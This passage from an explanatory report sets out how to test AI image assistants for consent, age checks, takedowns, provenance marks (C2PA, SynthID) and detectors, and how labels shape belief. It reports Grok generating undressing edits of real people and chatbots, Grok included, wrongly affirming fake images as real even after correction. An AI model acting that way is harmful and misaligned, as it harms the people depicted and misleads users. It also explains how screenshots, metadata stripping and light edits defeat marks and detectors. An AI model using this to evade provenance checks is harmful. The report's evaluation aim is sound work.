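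To test how the assistant handles identity, one volunteer can upload a photograph of themselves and ask the assistant to give them a new coat in the picture. A second volunteer then uploads the same photograph and requests the same edit twice, first claiming to be the person shown and then admitting they have no permission. If the assistant refuses only the last request, its check on consent relies on the user's honesty. The test should also include a series of small edits, since the final picture may show something the first volunteer never approved.

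Developers can test age checks separately, using ordinary photographs of clothed children, with their parents' permission and without requesting any edits. The most important result is how often the check mistakes a minor for an adult. Suppose its age estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. With a cut-off at 18, it would classify 37 percent of 17-year-olds as adults. A cut-off at 25 would reduce that to 0.4 percent, but the check would then classify 84 percent of 22-year-olds as minors. The higher cut-off is easy to justify for edits that expose more of the body.

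A test also has to cover what happens after an image is published. Bouchaud found most of the Grok pictures still online on 2 January, although some were only a day old. With the platform's agreement, volunteers can post harmless edits of themselves from test accounts, report them as unauthorised and time the response. A natural benchmark is 48 hours, the limit the US Take It Down Act sets for platforms to remove intimate images, including fakes, after a valid request.

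Average removal times can mislead if they leave out images that were never removed. If a platform removes 60 of 100 reported images within six hours and leaves the other 40 online, its average removal time will be six hours or less. Testers should instead report the share still online after an hour, two days and a month, and search for copies. According to Ofcom (2026), X has agreed to similar monitoring for hate and terror posts, with targets for review times and quarterly data for the regulator.

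### The cost of blocking legitimate edits

A filter that reacts to bare skin would block legitimate edits. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, an artist may be retouching a nude portrait with the model's consent, and a parent may want to remove a stranger from the background of a beach photograph.

The EU ban allows some of these edits. Changing an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A filter could apply a similar rule by comparing the picture before and after the edit. It would allow the parent's request and the artist's retouching, but the surgeon might need a specialised tool with a record of the patient's consent.

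The number of wrongful blocks also depends on the mix of harmful and legitimate requests. Suppose Products A and B both catch 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly block 1 percent of legitimate ones. Each week, Product A blocks about a million legitimate edits and stops 9,900 harmful ones, or roughly 100 legitimate edits blocked for each harmful one stopped. Product B blocks 40,000 legitimate edits and stops 990,000 harmful ones, or about one legitimate edit blocked for every 25 harmful ones stopped.

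Even 100 wrongful blocks for each harmful edit stopped may be acceptable when the harmful edits undress people. A parent who is wrongly blocked from removing a stranger from a photograph can use ordinary editing software instead, but a person shown in a fake nude can't make others forget it. The same ratio would be hard to defend for changes to a coat or a background. Testers should therefore measure wrongful blocks separately for each type of edit, and for men and women in similar clothes, because a filter with a low average rate of wrongful blocks could still block most photographs of women at the beach.

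## Checking whether generated images can be identified later

A woman who finds an edited photograph of herself online may have to convince a platform, an employer or the police that it is fake. Because she doesn't have the conversation that produced it, her chances depend on what marks the assistant left in the picture and whether they survived screenshots and reposts.

### C2PA metadata, watermarks and detectors

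A company can attach provenance data to an image to record how it was made. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator adds a record to the file, which can include the tool used and the editing history, and signs it cryptographically so that software can check who issued it. Camera makers and news organisations also use C2PA for genuine photographs, so a checker has to read the record rather than treat its presence as a sign of AI.

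An invisible watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, is a signal in an image's pixels. It can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the metadata that holds the C2PA record. However, the watermark carries less information than the record.

A detector is a model that looks for signs that an image was generated, such as unusual noise or odd edges around letters. It can work on a picture that has no marks, but its result is only an estimate.

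| Method | What a positive result shows | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Which company's tool signed the file, often with details of what it did | Screenshots, resizing, a new file format, websites that strip metadata |
| SynthID watermark | A tool that adds this watermark produced or processed the pixels | Heavy editing, tools built to remove it |
| Detector | The picture resembles generated images the detector has learned to recognise | Compression, small edits, new generators |

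OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to its generated images since 2024. It also adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 and opened a public tool that checks for both, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The September system card for Images 2.5 lists both for images from ChatGPT, the API and Codex, the company's coding agent.

A positive result from the tool is strong evidence of where a picture came from. OpenAI says errors are rare but gives no rate, and it warns that a positive result doesn't confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited or in the right context. For example, a forged safety certificate would carry the same marks as a correct chart of the housing charity's results.

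The tool checks a file for signs that OpenAI's products processed it, so a genuine photograph that someone brightened in ChatGPT may also test positive. This matters more for an assistant that both reads files and generates images than for a generator that works only from prompts, because many of the assistant's images start as uploads. A landlord could discredit a tenant's genuine photograph of a mouldy wall by running it through ChatGPT and circulating the marked copy.

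A negative result is weak evidence that a picture was not AI-generated. OpenAI lists four reasons why its tool might find nothing in a picture that OpenAI's products made: someone stripped the metadata, the watermark degraded, the picture came from an unsupported source, or it was made before OpenAI added these marks. A picture with a negative result could also come from another company's generator.

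### Testing whether the marks survive

The tester needs a few hundred generated pictures and at least as many genuine ones. Both sets go through the same steps:

1. Check the original file as soon as it is downloaded.
2. Take a screenshot and check that.
3. Compress the original at several strengths and check each copy.
4. Ask another company's product for a small edit to the original, such as a different colour of curtain, and check the result.

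Each step should start from the original, so that the tester can see which one destroyed a mark. Some pictures should also go through all the steps in a row, as pictures that spread online often do. These results are invented:

| | C2PA record found | Watermark found | Detector flags a generated picture | Detector flags a genuine picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 100% | 100% | 85% | 5% |
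| Screenshot | 0% | 96% | 78% | 8% |
| Strong compression | 40% | 88% | 60% | 15% |
| Edit in another product | 0% | 70% | 75% | 60% |

The last row shows why the genuine pictures have to go through every step. After the edit, the detector still flags three-quarters of the generated pictures, but it also flags 60 percent of the genuine photographs, because the second product has redrawn part of them. These photographs are no longer entirely genuine, so the tester should report them separately.

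Editing a picture in another company's product can also leave it with both companies' marks or only the second company's. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but OpenAI's tool looks only for OpenAI's own watermarks. If someone forges a certificate with ChatGPT and then changes the date with Gemini, a check might identify only Google. The tester should therefore record which company's mark each tool finds.

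Uploading the images to social media is a useful fifth step, because platforms recognise different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram, which belongs to the same company as Meta AI, recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

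The test images should cover every way the assistant can produce a picture. A chart that ChatGPT plots with code may not pass through the image model, and OpenAI doesn't state on its help page whether such charts get the marks. The assistant can also put a graphic in a PDF or slide deck. OpenAI's checking tool accepts PDFs, so a tester can compare the results for the same graphic as an image file and inside a PDF.

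False alarms from a watermark detector should be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If a detector finds no watermark in 300 genuine pictures, its false alarm rate could be as high as 1 percent, by the same calculation used for filters with no failures. At that rate, a platform that checked a million genuine pictures a day would mislabel 10,000 of them.

### What the law requires and what companies offer

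Two laws now require companies to make it possible to identify generated images later. One of them, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than originally planned. It requires a company whose generator has more than 1 million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether the company's own system made or altered an image, video or audio file. The tool must also display any provenance data it finds about the system.

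The act also sets requirements for visible and hidden disclosures in generated content, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). A 2025 amendment added duties for large online platforms, websites that host AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. The duties covering social media and recording devices had not yet begun when the law took effect, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

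The EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on the same day, and the two governments coordinated the timing. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, all AI providers in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way. The 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a voluntary code also agreed to build a detector. In October, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the act.

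In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for dedicated public detectors at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have none. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator. A detector failed this standard if it missed a single image, so the result doesn't show how unreliable the others were. Some companies may also have added or improved detectors since August.

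California doesn't require marks that other companies' tools can read, as Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center pointed out in the interview with Hendrix. Even if every company complied, the woman with the edited photograph might therefore have to try one tool after another. If she tried 13 tools on a genuine photograph, each with an independent 1 percent false alarm rate, the chance that at least one would wrongly flag it as AI-generated would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 percent.

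### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Most people who wonder whether a picture is authentic won't know about these tools and may ask a chatbot instead. In 2026, Brennan Center researchers used various AI products to make fake evidence of election fraud, then uploaded the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Ahmed reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even about pictures they had made themselves. Norden adds that some linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers.

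When the researchers repeated the test after 2 August, the chatbots still failed to spot generated images, despite California's new law. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explains that most of them weren't checking for the digital labels that the law requires. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It read the metadata, identified more of the fakes, and gave more cautious answers, which included the caveat that missing metadata didn't settle whether an image was generated. The labels can therefore help a chatbot only if the company connects it to software that reads them.

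The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found similar errors in everyday use. In August it published a list of 39 major errors that chatbots had made over five months when asked about false claims and misleading content. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted as real a generated image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok still called that picture real after Full Fact had written about it.

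OpenAI and Google objected to parts of the method, including the use of the API, older models, and links instead of image files. The objections are reasonable if the list is used as a guide to the companies' current apps, since a chatbot that receives only a link may never see the picture. But people paste links into chatbots, so a test should include links and report those results separately. The 39 errors also don't give an error rate.

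Genuine footage was also mistaken for AI-generated footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly made this error with footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, where only the caption was wrong. A test of chatbots therefore also needs genuine pictures, some with false captions.

### Why a model may not recognise its own picture

An assistant can fail to recognise a picture it generated, because generating an image doesn't give the model a searchable memory of it. When someone uploads the picture in a new conversation, the earlier conversation is no longer in the context window. The model that answers may not be the one that generated the picture, and it may receive only the pixels, without the metadata. The watermark is in those pixels, but reading it takes a separate decoder.

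Without these aids, the model has to judge the picture by how it looks, and the generator was built to make it look real. A researcher quoted by RNZ (2025) argued that such systems can produce images that resemble reality but can't judge whether anyone could tell the difference. The case involved a fake photograph, viewed more than a million times, that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted over a corruption scandal, in Portugal. Google's AI search mode identified it as authentic, although its creator had made it with Google's own Nano Banana.

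Chatbots often compensate by searching the web. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains that they mostly turn a picture into words and search for those words, which can lead them to a different picture of a similar scene. In the Tow Center's 2025 test of seven chatbots on ten genuine news photographs, only 14 of 280 answers were completely correct.

Searching helps when other people have already written about the story. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real. With the most successful prompt, it was right 43 percent of the time with the picture alone, 79 percent with search results alone and 100 percent with both. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 stories, and GPT-4o was not asked whether AI had made the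 pictures. Still, the results suggest that it relied far more on the search than on the picture. Searching would help less with an edited photograph of a private person, because there would be no news coverage to find.

A tester can find out how a chatbot recognises a generated picture by showing it the same picture in several ways. If it recognises the picture only in the conversation that produced it, it is using the conversation. If it recognises the original file in a new conversation but not a screenshot, it is probably reading the metadata. If it also recognises the screenshot, it may be reading the watermark, finding the picture online or judging its appearance. The tester can rule out an online match by using unpublished pictures and turning off search.

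### Detectors and generated documents

If an image's identifying marks are gone, a detector may be the only automatic way left to check whether it was generated. Researchers have mostly developed detectors on photographs of people, animals and scenes, and these detectors work less well on the invoices and certificates that a combined assistant can forge.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in September in *Beyond Natural Images*. They used the same image models and settings to make altered versions of 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files so that detectors couldn't identify the generated pictures by their file format. They left out many older detectors because an earlier benchmark had found that such compression reduced their accuracy to nearly 50 percent, which is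 no better than chance.

The researchers tested six detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted 95 percent of the genuine images. The best, DDA, caught 72.7 percent of the generated natural images but only 59.4 percent of the generated documents. All six were worse at telling generated images from genuine ones when the images were documents.

Light alterations were the hardest to catch. DDA caught 23 percent of the documents that the model FLUX.1-dev had changed only slightly, and 58 percent of those the model had redrawn almost completely. A landlord who changes the address and date on a real certificate also leaves most of it unchanged, but the comparison isn't exact, because FLUX.1-dev altered the whole image slightly instead of changing a few words.

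Fu and colleagues think documents are harder for detectors because so much of a page is blank. Detectors often examine only a square from the middle of a picture, which may contain little evidence. When the researchers tried 25 squares from each picture, the highest score was well above the middle square's score, and the gap was larger for documents. Areas with more text also gave detectors more evidence.

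Running the detector on all 25 squares and keeping the highest score gives a genuine document 25 chances of a false alarm. If each square had an independent 5 percent chance, 72 percent of genuine documents would be wrongly flagged. Overlapping squares make the real figure lower, but the tester still has to set a new threshold using genuine documents. Training detectors on documents is a more direct remedy, and it closed part of the gap in the study.

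### What a flag is worth

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 documents, of which 2 percent are generated, and uses DDA with the error rates from the study.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 119 | 81 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 609 | 9,391 | 10,000 |

Only 119 of the 609 flagged documents are generated, or about one in five. An insurer that rejected every flagged document would wrongly reject documents from 490 honest customers and still pay out on the 81 fakes the detector missed. The detector is more useful for deciding which claims to check by phone. Calling the issuers of the 609 flagged documents would expose 119 fakes, compared with about 12 for 609 documents chosen at random.

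Some public detectors wrongly flag much more than 5 percent of genuine images. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for NewsGuard. Overall, the detectors labeled 13.33 percent of genuine images as AI-generated, and one mislabeled 40 percent. If each detector was tested on the same number of genuine images, these percentages could come from as few as 15 images per detector, so the ranking of individual detectors is uncertain. At the overall rate, the insurer would wrongly flag about 1,300 customers. NewsGuard warns that people can also use a false flag to dismiss a genuine photograph that embarrasses them.

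Results from tests on older generators may also be too optimistic. In August, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled pictures from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 for *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*. The pictures include natural scenes, structured pages such as receipts and tables, and mixtures of the two such as social media posts, with text in Chinese and English. The researchers made them from written prompts, from written descriptions of real pictures, and by editing real pictures directly.

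The second method resembles the old arrangement of ChatGPT and DALL·E, in which only words passed between the models. A combined assistant uses the third when a user uploads a receipt and asks for a higher total. The researchers expect these edits to be especially hard to detect because the traces may be confined to a small area, and they show an example that a multimodal model failed to notice.

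Existing detectors did worse on these pictures than on older benchmarks. The researchers' own detector, which analyses textures and page structure separately, was more consistent. But they also designed the dataset, so the detector still needs testing on pictures that other people have collected.

### How labels change what people believe

Correctly labeling a picture doesn't necessarily help the people who see it, because the label shows how the picture was made but not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels by surveying 1,354 people, who judged news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images.

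Labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images, as lawmakers intend. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. People seem to have treated the label as a warning about the claim and its absence as reassurance. Earlier research on fact-checking labels found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people trusted unlabelled posts more because they assumed someone had checked them.

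Labelling errors could make both side effects worse. If a detector wrongly labels a genuine photograph, people may doubt a true claim, just as they doubted true claims with correctly labelled images. If a screenshot removes a fake's marks and the platform shows no label, the fake may seem more credible than it would on a platform without labels. A test of a labelling system should therefore include wrong and missing labels, and measure belief in true and false claims separately.

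Accurate labels could also hurt the charity. If ChatGPT turns the charity's annual report into a correct graphic, an "AI-generated" label may lead donors to reject its figures, which is under-reliance. An experiment could show donors correct and incorrect versions of the graphic with no label, a plain AI label, or an AI label that links to the figures' page in the report. The linked label would be worth using if it restored belief in the correct version without raising belief in the incorrect one.
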